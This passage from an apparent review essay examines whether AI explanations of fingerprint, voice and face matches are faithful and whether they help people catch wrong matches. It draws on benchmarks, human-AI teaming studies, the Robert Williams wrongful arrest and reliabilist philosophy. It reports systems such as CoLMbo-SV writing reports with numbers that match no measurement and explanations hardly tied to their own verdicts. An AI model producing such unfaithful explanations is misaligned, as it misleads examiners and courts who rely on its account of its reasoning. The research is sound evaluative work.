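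For fingerprints, the wording of the question can change a model's answer. In *SLAPBench*, Pyakurel and Murshed (2026) gave five models pairs of images, each showing four fingers of one hand. When the question included a sentence saying that captures of the same finger vary slightly, four open models answered "same person" for at least 98.9 percent of different-person pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 50.9 percent with the sentence and 20.2 percent without it. Asking for a score from 0 to 100 worked better and gave Claude an equal error rate of 11.75 percent. The researchers did not study written reasons, but if a model finds every pair alike, its explanations cannot help people tell true matches from false ones.

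### Reports with measurements in them

A claim about a voice is easier to check if it contains a measurement. Two recent systems therefore give their explanations a fixed structure. In *SpeakerLLM*, Nam, Heo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to report on the recording conditions, then on how well the speakers' profiles agree, and finally on whether the speakers are the same person. Each profile covers sex, age, region, pitch and the brightness of the voice. The training examples include different speakers with similar profiles and single speakers whose profiles seem to conflict, so that the model does not decide whether the speakers are the same person from the profiles' agreement alone.

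SpeakerLLM's verdicts were right 97.1 percent of the time, but its summaries of whether the profiles agreed were right only 63.6 percent of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 52.9 percent of the time. The verdicts are far too accurate to rest mainly on such summaries. An untrained person could follow the report, but it probably leaves out most of what produced the verdict. Nam and colleagues checked the text against their labels and left testing what caused the verdict to future work.

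*CoLMbo-SV* goes further and puts measurements into the report. A program measures 18 properties of each recording, including average pitch, breathiness, the resonances of the vocal tract and background noise. Separately, a speaker network turns each recording into an embedding of 192 numbers. A small version of Gemma 4 receives the measurements as text and the embeddings in a converted form, then writes a report that ends in a verdict. The designers let the verdict draw on more than the 18 properties because they wanted it to use information that nobody can name.

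As with VerLM, the language model that wrote the training reports was given the correct answer. The designers knew that such models tend to rationalise and to cite numbers that are not in the data, so they had a program compare every number with the measurements and reject any report in which more than 20 percent of the numbers did not match. A second language model checked for other errors, such as swapping the two speakers.

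On a standard set of celebrity recordings, CoLMbo-SV had an equal error rate of 0.99 percent, compared with 4.83 percent for the best other system that wrote reports and 0.90 percent for ECAPA-TDNN, which writes none. When the designers directly compared the embeddings from CoLMbo-SV's own speaker network, the rate was only 0.34 percent, so passing the decision through a language model nearly tripled it.

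About 82 percent of the numbers in the reports matched a measurement. A report contains about 100 numbers, so about 18 fail the check in a typical report, and only 0.2 percent of reports had no failures. The check is also lenient, because a number passes if it is within 0.5 or 5 percent of any measurement of either recording. In one sample report, breathiness was 0.51 for one speaker and 0.55 for the other, so a false value of 0.9 would have passed.

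The model had to receive the measurements as text to report them accurately. When it received them as learned lists of numbers instead, the equal error rate fell to 0.76 percent, but only 69 percent of the numbers in its reports matched the measurements. For two voices with average pitches of 146.4 and 356.1 hertz, this version wrote 111.2 and 206.2, while the version given text copied the correct figures.

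A report full of correct numbers may still not explain the verdict, and *CoLMbo-SV* is unusual in testing whether its reports do. For each of 20 vocal features, the designers looked for a direction in the embeddings, as Manojlovska and colleagues did for moustaches. They then calculated how much a small change along each direction would alter the verdict, and picked the three features with the largest effect for each of 600 pairs of recordings. The reports mentioned 52.3 percent of these features. As a control, the designers compared each report with the top three features of another pair chosen at random, and the reports mentioned 49.6 percent of those.

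The reports were therefore hardly more faithful to the verdicts they explained than to unrelated verdicts. Naming the three features in the instructions made no difference, and 79 percent of the reports still discussed exactly the same features as before. The reports also discussed the short delay before the voice starts in sounds like "p" and "b", although the embeddings barely record it. Background noise affected the verdict even though it is not evidence of who is speaking, so a faithful report would sometimes have to mention it.

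CoLMbo-SV's reports are only partly intelligible, since few jurors could argue about jitter or a ratio of harmonics to noise. But a phonetician could measure both again, which is an advantage over a description like "a prominent jawline". It is less clear whether the similarities distinguish one speaker from another. Many reports end with a statistical sentence based on how much one speaker's voice normally varies. In one example, the differences were well within that range, and the sentence read "same speaker, high confidence". But the calculation ignores how often different speakers are equally close, which is one of the two quantities in a likelihood ratio. The designers did not evaluate these sentences, and they acknowledge in their appendix that similarity alone does not measure the strength of evidence.

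### An experiment that could show faithfulness

CoLMbo-SV's test relies on calculated sensitivities, and its designers say that interventions would be better. Researchers have begun to develop intervention methods for pictures. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), a program edits the picture to change one feature that the explanation names, and the vision-language model answers the same question again. A language model then checks whether the new answer fits the change and whether the new explanation reflects it. The original explanation passes for that feature only if both are true.

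A match depends on many features, so changing one of them may rightly leave the verdict unchanged. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) allows for cases where other valid evidence remains after the edit. For matching, measuring how far the score moves would be better. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does something similar by checking whether explanations mention an object more often when removing it changes the model's answer probabilities more. Across eight open models, explanations written after the answer did better on this test than reasoning written before it.

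Suppose a vision-language model gives two photographs a score of 0.90 and writes that the jaws are alike. An experiment on that sentence could go like this:

1. Change the shape of the jaw in one photograph, leave everything else alone, and ask for a new score.
2. Do the same with features that the text did not mention, such as the nose, using edits of similar size.
3. Redraw the jaw in its original shape. Editing programs leave traces, and this shows how much the traces alone affect the score.
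4. Repeat all this with several hundred pairs, and compare the edits that matter for each pair with the explanation of that pair and with the explanation of another.

The sentence about the jaw was faithful if the new jaw lowers the score to 0.70, while the new nose lowers it only to 0.88 and the redrawn jaw only to 0.89. If the new nose lowers it to 0.50, the text left out something more important. If the explanations of other pairs predict the changes equally well, the model is using a template. Scores given only in steps of 0.05 could hide small effects, so the experimenter should use the probabilities behind the model's answer where they are available.

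Invented features are easier to catch. The experimenter can cover the ears in both photographs and see whether the text still calls them similar.

To test a language model's explanation of another matcher's score, the experimenter must rerun that matcher. If GPT-4o writes that AdaFace matched two men because of their jaws, the experimenter must alter the jaw in one of the photos and run AdaFace again. Running GPT-4o again would show only whether GPT-4o had detected the change.

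## Do explanations help people catch a wrong match?

The guards and Jager could have stopped the match at the Peppermill, but none of them did. Border agencies and police forces keep people in the process partly to catch the software's mistakes, and a readable explanation seems an obvious way to help those people. Psychologists have studied how people compare two faces after seeing a machine's verdict, but mostly when the machine gave a verdict or a score without explaining it. Their results show how much room there is for an explanation to help.

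### The label beside the faces

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces already labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved" on the screen. The label was right for 60 percent of the pairs and wrong for 20 percent. In all three experiments, people were less accurate on the wrongly labelled pairs, possibly because the labels drew attention away from the faces.

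Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this idea with 376 volunteers and analysed the results from 343 of them. Each volunteer rated twelve pairs on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Some saw no labels. The rest saw labels that were wrong half the time, and believed the labels came from a computer or from another person.

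| Label | Different-person pairs accepted as the same | Same-person pairs accepted as the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how much likeness people required before answering "same", much as moving a matcher's threshold would. They did not measurably affect how well people told the two kinds of pair apart, which counts against the idea that the labels were distracting. Labels from a computer and from a person had the same effect, although the volunteers had said they distrusted other people more often than computers. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, later found that an algorithm's decision influenced people more when the faces wore masks.

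These figures also show that a guard's second opinion is weak evidence, and weaker still if the guard has already seen the matcher's verdict. When people saw the label "same", their agreement had a likelihood ratio of about 2.9 (0.72 ÷ 0.25), compared with about 3.7 (0.70 ÷ 0.19) for an answer of "same" from people who saw no label.

### Working with a system that is usually right

Real matchers are right far more than half the time, so people have better reason to follow them. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) used a real network's verdicts on 168 difficult pairs of faces. The network had classified every pair correctly, so they reversed a few verdicts close to its threshold to create mistakes for people to catch. Participants judged half the pairs alone and half with a line reading "Computer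 says", followed by "same" or "different". In most of the experiments, the researchers told participants exactly how accurate the system was. They also asked participants to correct any verdict they thought was wrong.

Two later studies used similar methods. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, also asked people how much they trusted the system. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, removed the faces from the screen after two, five or ten seconds.

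| Experiment | People given the aid | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Accuracy of the aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, verdict only | 53 | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and Hancock, verdict and score | 48 | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and Hancock, less accurate aid | 45 | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% |
| Carragher and Hancock, poor aid | 46 | 73.9% | 73.6% | 54.8% |
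| Carragher and colleagues | 160 | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

The good systems all made people more accurate, but people would have done better by copying the systems' answers. Instead, people overruled many correct verdicts and accepted many wrong ones. In the first experiment, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on the different-person pairs that the system had wrongly called "same", although there were only two such pairs. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues compared these results with statistical models of teamwork and found that the results resembled some of the least efficient models.

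People can miss even a system's obvious mistakes. Carragher and Hancock gave one group a system that was wrong only about pairs that more than 89 percent of people judge correctly on their own. Participants often failed to correct these mistakes, and they did no better overall than a group whose system was wrong about difficult pairs.

Hua and colleagues had people commit to an answer before they saw the system's verdict. When the system was wrong, people's accuracy still fell by 31 to 45 percent of its original level, depending on how long they had seen the faces. They switched to the system's answer on 33 percent of these pairs when they had been guessing and on 6.7 percent when they had been definite. When the system was right, they switched on 30 and 6.7 percent. These percentages include answers that already agreed with the system, so they only roughly measure how people handled a disagreement.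 Whether people switched depended heavily on how sure they felt and little on whether the system was right. They could not look at the faces again before deciding.

In Carragher and colleagues' study, people who trusted the system gained more from it, but on average even they were less accurate than the system alone, which scored 95 percent. A few participants scored 100 percent, so people can follow a good matcher and still correct its mistakes. Only 12 of the 160 participants had expected to do better than the system.

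### What a score adds

A score near the threshold should make people more careful. In Carragher and Hancock's second experiment, the system's two mistakes had scores of 0.45 and 0.55 against a threshold of 0.50, which is about as clear a warning as a score can provide. People who saw scores did slightly better than those who saw only verdicts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

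Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, looked for subtler effects by asking people how confident they were. Only 16 of the 160 pairs showed different people, to reflect the fact that most travellers carry their own passports. One group of 54 people saw the system's scores, and another of 56 saw only its verdicts. Both groups were equally good at telling the two kinds of pair apart, but the people who saw only verdicts drifted towards answering "match" and became overconfident about borderline pairs. Those who saw scores changed their confidence less when the score was borderline. This is a benefit, but the system made no mistakes, so the study could not test whether scores help people catch them.

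A score can also change how similar two faces look. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 people a surveillance picture of a suspect alongside three lookalikes, none of them the suspect. They randomly gave the lookalikes scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated a lookalike's resemblance to the suspect at 4.2 on average when the score was 98 and 3.2 when it was 84. But the scores had no effect on whom they picked as the culprit. About three quarters picked somebody, and their choices were split almost evenly among the three lookalikes.

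In a second task with other faces, the lookalikes had random biographies instead of scores. Of the people who picked somebody, 51 percent chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes before, and about a quarter chose each of the others. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may bias people more than a number does, but they can't be sure because the first task showed white men and the second showed Black men. The screen in the first task also listed facial features that the program had supposedly compared, a crude explanation. Every candidate had such a list, so the experiment can't show whether the lists mattered.

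In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026), 180 untrained people used a copy of the Italian police's search screen, which returns 50 candidates. Similarity percentages had no significant effect on accuracy overall. The layout had more effect. People answered correctly 67 percent of the time when they saw the candidates in a grid and 57 percent when they saw them one at a time. In the one-at-a-time layout, people told to ignore the percentages made about 47 side-by-side comparisons over ten lists, against 27 for people who saw no percentages, but the extra comparisons didn't make them more accurate.

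### Would professionals do better?

Nearly all these participants were members of the public, and some professionals would surely do better. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* notes that trained facial examiners consistently outperform other people at comparing faces. But experience alone is not enough. Carragher and Hancock describe an experiment in which passport staff who used face recognition every day had to find a person among eight candidates, or decide that the person was missing. Like students, they made mistakes on more than half of the lists.

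Skill at comparing samples may not keep people from being swayed by a machine's suggestion either. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study in which researchers shuffled the candidate lists from a fingerprint search system before giving them to working examiners. Although the examiners had no score or explanation to go on, they spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

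There is less evidence about facial examiners who see a matcher's verdict, but many people who run face searches are not examiners. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report that found only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Experiments on the public may be a reasonable guide to users like these.

### Guessing what a model chose

None of these experiments tested the effect of giving people a reason for the verdict. *Why do These Match?* (Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues, 2019) did test reasons on people, but on a different task that didn't involve identifying human faces. Its method, SANE, explains the score that a model gives to two pictures by combining a saliency map with a named attribute, such as "golden" or "striped". SANE chooses the attribute based on how likely it is to be in the picture, how well its location fits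 the bright parts of the map, and how much it generally affects the model's scores.

The study used one model that judged whether clothes and accessories go together and another that judged whether two pictures show the same kind of animal. In the user study, 59 people saw pictures A, B and C and guessed whether the model had scored B or C as the better match for A. Different groups saw different explanations.

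| Explanation | Correct guesses, fashion | Correct guesses, animals | Found it helpful, fashion | Found it helpful, animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 42.0% | | |
| Random map | 66.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 18.2% |
| Saliency map | 56.7% | 53.8% | 100% | 87.5% |
| SANE's attribute | 68.9% | 61.3% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Saliency map and SANE's attribute | 70.0% | 52.5% | 55.6% | 62.5% |

With fashion pictures, everybody who saw a saliency map found it helpful, but they guessed worse than people who saw no explanation. People who saw named attributes did better, which supports the earlier point that people need to know what the model responded to as well as where. However, each version of the study had only about eight people, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The gap between people's opinions of the maps and their performance is more worrying, because a vendor who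 asked customers only for their opinions would have concluded that the maps were a success.

Even a large improvement in this game would not show that explanations help people catch mistakes. The right answer was whatever the model's output had been, so a user who learned to make the same errors would score perfectly. A guard could learn to predict that the Peppermill's software would match Killinger with M.E. without getting any better at seeing that they were different men.

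*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) says that saliency maps are claimed to help people detect errors, and calls for researchers to test this. It adds that a map may highlight what supports a prediction without showing that other evidence is absent. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with saliency maps, includes one on classifying faces. That experiment led to a warning that people may copy a machine's errors when its explanations are easy to use.

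### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. An analyst at the Michigan State Police searched a database of photographs using a poor still from the shop's camera, which showed a man in a baseball cap. The search returned 243 candidates, ranked by similarity. The ninth was an old driver's license photograph of Robert Williams, who lived in a nearby suburb. The analyst decided Williams was the best match and sent his picture to the Detroit police. The report carried a warning in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

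A detective put the picture in an array of six and showed the array to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams. In January 2020, police arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it next to his face and told them it wasn't him. He recalls one of them saying the computer must have got it wrong. Prosecutors dropped the case, and Kashmir Hill reported it in *The New York Times* that June.

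Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face search, or on a search followed directly by a photo lineup. They need independent evidence linking a person found by a face search to the crime before they can put that person in a lineup. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to review earlier cases in which police used it to get arrest warrants.

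Police elsewhere have repeated the mistake. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a face search turned up his photo and the victim picked him from a photo array. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. Prosecutors later dropped that case too.

An explanation of the software's score probably would not have prevented Robert Williams's arrest. A map highlighting the nose in both photos, or a sentence saying the cheeks were similar, would have given the detective more reason to accept the match. The detective would have learned more from being told that an analyst had passed over eight candidates with higher scores. An explanation of the score leaves this out because the analyst's choice was not part of the calculation.

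### Something to check or something to believe

An explanation might help people catch a wrong match by giving them something to check, or it might make the error harder to catch because detail is persuasive. Experiments on other tasks support both possibilities. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer logic questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make them more accurate than the advice alone did.

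Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes and an AI system that suggested an exit. When the mazes were hard, explanations made people less likely to accept a wrong suggestion. Tracing a drawn route is much easier than solving a maze, and a route to the wrong exit has to cross a wall.

Explanations of a face match usually have nothing like that wall to show that the match is wrong. In the previous section, Gemma confidently described two different people, and every detail may have been accurate. A reader who checks such a description carefully will find no errors in it and trust the match more.

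Checking an explanation works better when a wrong match is likely to make at least one of its claims false. Lines between the minutiae of two fingerprints come fairly close to meeting this condition, because a wrong match would usually include some lines that an examiner can see are wrong. A reader may also notice when a language model invents a scar, if the picture is clear enough to show there isn't one. An explanation that lists differences is more useful than one that lists only similarities, but it doesn't guarantee that the reader will catch a wrong match. Jager had a list of differences on M.E.'s license and explained them away.

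Whether an explanation helps also depends on the person's situation. Someone with good pictures, enough time and training in what to look for can use it as a list of things to examine, but a person who is unsure, hurried or looking at a blurred image has little basis for questioning it. Hua and colleagues' participants deferred most often when they had been guessing, and an explanation would probably have made them defer more often.

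To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to count how often people accept correct matches and wrong ones. Suppose that people who see only a verdict accept 90 of 100 correct matches and 40 of 100 wrong ones, and that explanations raise these numbers to 95 and 60. People then accept more correct matches, but their acceptance is weaker evidence that a match is correct, because its likelihood ratio falls from 2.25 (90/40) to about 1.6 (95/60). A third group should see explanations taken from other pairs. If those raise acceptance just as much, people are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

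Until somebody runs such experiments with real examiners and a matcher's real mistakes, it is safer to have people judge the faces first. Stewart and Kukucka recommend that users record a decision before they see any score, and document any later change. Carragher and Hancock note that averaging the independent judgements of people and algorithms can be more accurate than either alone, which requires people to judge before the algorithm's verdict can influence them. The examiner can then see the explanation and, if it points out a scar they missed, change the decision and record why.

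## When is it rational to rely on a match nobody can explain?

Since explanations may not help people catch a wrong match, it might make more sense to ask how often the matcher is right. Most of us treat digital thermometers this way. We couldn't explain how they work, but we believe them because they are usually right. Philosophers call the general view reliabilism. According to reliabilists, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. For a matcher, the argument goes like this:

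1. If a method has a known low error rate in the relevant conditions, people are justified in believing its results.
2. This matcher has a known low error rate in the conditions of this case.
3. So people are justified in believing this match without any further reasons.

### Accuracy before explanation

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used medicine to argue that accuracy should come before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium for half a century although no one is certain how it works. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to remove as much of a cancerous breast as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials disproved the theory. London concludes that when people know little about causes, careful testing matters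 more than knowing how something works, and that choosing a simpler but less accurate diagnostic program would then harm patients. He would limit each program to the tasks it has been tested on.

The comparison with medicine has limits. A patient risks a wrong diagnosis but also benefits from accurate ones, while an innocent person picked out by a police search is harmed by a method that mostly benefits others. Doctors also tend to notice when a treatment fails, but if an innocent suspect pleads guilty, the police may never learn that the match was wrong. The matcher will then seem more accurate in use than it is.

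Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeals judge reviewing a verdict asks whether the stated reasons are sound, not what was going on in the trial judge's mind. Babic and colleagues think we should treat algorithms the same way, and that we can trust a reliable, justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

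A low error rate is a normative reason to rely on a match, and so is a rare scar in both photographs, even if the scar played no part in the score. But Babic and colleagues mostly discuss a different kind of justification. Their main example is a patient who wants to know why an algorithm put him low in the queue for a kidney, and the answer depends on whether the distribution of benefits and harms is ethically acceptable. Ethics can't settle whether Killinger was M.E., which is a question of fact, but it does bear on who should suffer from the mistakes. A police force with a very accurate matcher might still owe people an explanation of why most of its false matches fall on one group.

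### What makes a matcher reliable?

The philosopher Juan Durán has developed reliabilism for computers in the most detail. Durán and Formanek (2018) applied it to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* and called it computational reliabilism. Durán (2026) extends it to machine learning in *Beyond Transparency*. In his definition, a person is justified in believing an output if it came from a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. He adds that reliability is more than a track record, because it is a tendency to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including those that haven't come up yet. A matcher that has been right about ten thousand passport photographs may still be unreliable with grainy stills.

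Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, apply this to evidence in criminal cases. Durán's three co-authors work at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. They describe three kinds of evidence that a system is reliable:

- Technical evidence includes error rates, tests on data like the case at hand, and good software practice.
- Scientific evidence includes the knowledge that the task is possible at all. We know that faces and voices differ enough to identify people.
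- Social evidence includes peer review, agreed standards, certified experts and acceptance by other scientists.

They argue that all three support using face and voice matchers. They expect expert witnesses to rely more on the technical evidence, and judges and juries to rely more on the social evidence.

Durán and colleagues use a notorious program from 2016 to show that accuracy alone is not enough reason to believe a program's outputs. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people, and reported an accuracy of 89.51 percent. When they retrained it on the same photographs with random labels, it did no better than guessing, which they took as a sign that the original result was real. Durán and colleagues reply that no sound theory connects faces with criminality, so we should not believe the outputs however accurate they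 seem.

The example may not fully support their argument, because the test was also flawed. The police supplied the photographs of criminals, while Wu and Zhang collected the others from the web, so the network could have learned to tell the two sources apart. Randomizing the labels could not have revealed this, because it also breaks the connection between label and source. A reliabilist who cares only about error rates can also reject the program, since nobody had measured its error rate at detecting criminals. Scientific knowledge is still useful, because an astonishing result should make people look harder for a flaw in the test.

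Social evidence seems the weakest of the three. Courts accepted fingerprint identification for about a century before anyone ran a large test of examiners' accuracy. The field had professional standards, certified experts and wide acceptance, and some examiners claimed that the method had no error rate. The method did turn out to be quite accurate, but its acceptance came before the testing and could not have shown this. Durán and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective way to weigh the different kinds of evidence, and that a few of them could have too much influence.

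*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* applies reliabilism to trust itself. On this account, someone's confidence in a system is justified if they formed it using a method of assessing systems that tends to produce the right amount of confidence. Jager did not form his impression of the casino's software this way, so his confidence would have been unjustified even if the software had been excellent.

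### How would anyone notice a failure?

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel grants that a system's record of success matters, but argues that people also need to see inside the system to detect artifacts, her term for results or behaviour that its designers did not expect or want.

Wu and Zhang's program is better evidence for her view than for Durán's. Mouth curvature was one of the features that distinguished the two groups. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading uses of data, pointed out that people look more cheerful in pictures they choose for the web than in pictures the police supply. The program may mostly have detected smiles. Knowing what it responded to made this flaw easy to suspect, just as knowing about the snow did in the case of the wolves and huskies.

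A reliabilist can answer that a better test would have caught both flaws. Testers could have used photographs from one source, or included pictures of huskies in snow. But testers include only the conditions they think of, and seeing what a system responds to can suggest new ones. Creel's argument is strongest for the scientific computing she writes about, where researchers often have no other way to check a result. Testers can check a matcher against people whose identities they know, so they hardly need to see inside it to measure its average error rate. Seeing inside matters more when a single case is unlike anything in the tests.

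Creel distinguishes three things people might know about a system: the rules by which it turns inputs into outputs, how the code carries out those rules, and what happened on a particular run, including the data and hardware. A face matcher's rules are the hardest of these to know because they are spread over millions of parameters. A particular run is much easier to record. An operator can keep the input picture, the cropped version, the software version, the threshold and the list of candidates. These records wouldn't explain why two embeddings are close together, but they can reveal a failure. If bad crops explain AdaFace's poor results in Estrada-Real and colleagues' test, anyone who looked at the cropped pictures would have seen the wrong faces.

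The two sides are fairly close. Durán and colleagues accept that a full explanation of an algorithm would increase our justification for believing it, but they deny that we need one.

### Compared with whom?

Refusing to rely on a matcher usually means relying on a person instead. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave people and machines the same 20 pairs of photographs, chosen to be difficult. The people included examiners, who were experts who write reports for courts, and reviewers, who made quicker decisions, for example on visa applications (UNSW, *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers*, 2018). There were also super-recognisers, who had a natural talent for faces. Everyone rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to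 certainly the same person. The table gives the chance that a same-person pair got a higher rating than a different-person pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Who judged | Score (median for groups of people) |
|---|---|
| 57 facial examiners | 0.93 |
| 30 facial reviewers | 0.87 |
| 13 super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 31 students | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
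| Algorithm from 2016 | 0.76 |
| Two algorithms from 2017 | 0.85 and 0.96 |
| One facial examiner combined with the best algorithm | 1.0 |

In two years, the algorithms improved from the level of a typical student to slightly above that of a typical examiner, even though the examiners had up to three months for the test and could use their own tools. Individuals within each group varied widely, which the group medians don't show.

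Phillips and colleagues combined an examiner with the algorithm by converting the algorithm's scores to the examiners' scale and averaging the two ratings. If an examiner's rating was +1 (slightly towards "same") and the algorithm's was −3 (strongly towards "different"), the combined rating was −1. This worked better than averaging two examiners, probably because a person and a machine make different mistakes. More than half of the combinations ranked the pairs without error, though 20 pairs are too few to show that such a team is nearly infallible. It also matters that the examiners had not seen the algorithm's answers.

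Averaging works best if people's ratings reflect how sure they ought to be. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners used the whole seven-point scale and agreed with each other more, while super-recognisers mostly gave very confident answers. In both groups, more confident people were more accurate.

Choosing from a machine's list of candidates is harder than judging a single pair. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compares seven super-recognisers with examiners and students on both tasks. The three groups scored 97, 90 and 82 percent respectively on pairs. On a test modelled on the work of passport officers who use face recognition software, they scored 76, 69 and 46 percent, so even the best group chose wrongly about a quarter of the time. Seven super-recognisers were too few to show that they were really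 better than the examiners.

Machines have improved a great deal since 2017. The network in Carragher and Hancock's experiments made no mistakes of its own on pairs that people working alone often got wrong. An ordinary person is no longer a sensible alternative to a leading matcher when the photographs are good, though a trained examiner may still be useful alongside the matcher when they are poor.

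Without a voice matcher, a judge or jury might simply listen to the recordings and decide for themselves. *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (2022), by Nabanita Basu, Geoffrey Stewart Morrison and colleagues, compared listeners with an automatic system under the conditions of a real case, in which one recording was a noisy telephone call and the other a police interview in an echoing room. The system did better than the listeners, some of whom knew the language and accent well. In a follow-up, the researchers found that listeners leaned towards hearing two different speakers, even when the recordings were of high quality. Voice matchers have also improved. ECAPA-TDNN, for example, has lower error rates than earlier systems.

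The listeners were not phoneticians, who would probably have done better. But Durán and colleagues point out that testing the phoneticians' method on many cases is infeasible because each comparison takes so much work. A court may therefore have to choose between an unexplained score with a measured error rate and an expert who gives reasons but whose error rate is not well known. If the two disagree, the expert's fluency is not a good reason to prefer the expert.

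Researchers have measured fingerprint examiners' errors more thoroughly. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners declared a match for about 0.1 percent of the pairs from different people and ruled one out for 7.5 percent of the pairs from the same finger. No two examiners made the same false match, so an independent second opinion would have caught every false match.

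Austin Hicklin and colleagues published a newer study in 2025, *Accuracy and reproducibility of latent print decisions on comparisons from searches of an automated fingerprint identification system*. It tested 156 examiners on marks and candidates from searches of the FBI's database, which made the different-person pairs unusually similar. The examiners identified 62.6 percent of the same-person pairs and wrongly excluded 4.2 percent. For most of the remaining same-person pairs, they found the mark unusable or the comparison inconclusive. They wrongly identified 0.2 percent of the different-person pairs, and one examiner made most of these errors. An identification therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 313 (62.6 ÷ 0.2) on average.

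Software has also become much better at finding the right person for a crime-scene mark, but police mostly use it to produce candidates. An examiner then decides, and can point to the minutiae. On the evidence so far, people who rely on a good fingerprint examiner get readable reasons and a low rate of false identifications. For faces and voices, getting more readable reasons usually means accepting more false identifications.

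### Ten million records

Suppose the police search 10 million records with a matcher whose false match rate is one in a million. About ten innocent people will match. If the culprit is in the database and also matches, there will be about eleven candidates, and one picked at random will have about a one in eleven chance of being the culprit.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. Before the search, the odds that any particular record belongs to the culprit are about one to 10 million. If the matcher never misses the right person, passing the threshold has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.000001, or a million. Multiplying the two gives odds of one to ten that a record that passes belongs to the culprit. If the culprit has only an even chance of being in the database, a randomly chosen candidate is right about one time in 22.

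The opening premise of the reliabilist argument needs revising, because a method can have a tiny error rate and still be wrong about most of the people it picks out. Durán and colleagues avoid this mistake by holding that a reliable system justifies belief in the likelihood ratio, not in the claim that the two samples come from the same person. Whether to believe that claim also depends on the other evidence.

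Picking a candidate at random from the list ignores the differences in their scores. Suppose only one in a billion pairs of records from different people scores as high as the top candidate, while nearly all pairs from the same person do. In 10 million records, we would expect 0.01 innocent people with such a score. If there is an even chance that the culprit is in the database, the odds that this candidate is the culprit are about 0.5 to 0.01, or 50 to 1. But these odds are reliable only if somebody has tested enough pairs of similar quality to establish the one-in-a-billion figure, which is unlikely for security footage.

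Other evidence can raise the odds just as much with less effort. Suppose phone records show that one of the eleven candidates was near the scene, and that only one in a thousand people in the database had been there. If the culprit was certainly there, this multiplies the odds that the candidate is the culprit by a thousand, from 1:10 to 100:1. An eyewitness who picks the same man from a photo array adds much less, because the software had already chosen him for his resemblance to the culprit.

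Fingerprint examiners face the same problem. Suppose a search returns 20 candidates, one of whom certainly left the mark, and no other evidence distinguishes them. The odds for each start at 1 to 19. Based on the average ratio from the 2025 study, an identification raises those odds to about 16 to 1, leaving roughly a 6 percent chance that it is wrong. A very clear mark would justify much more confidence, and a smudged one less.

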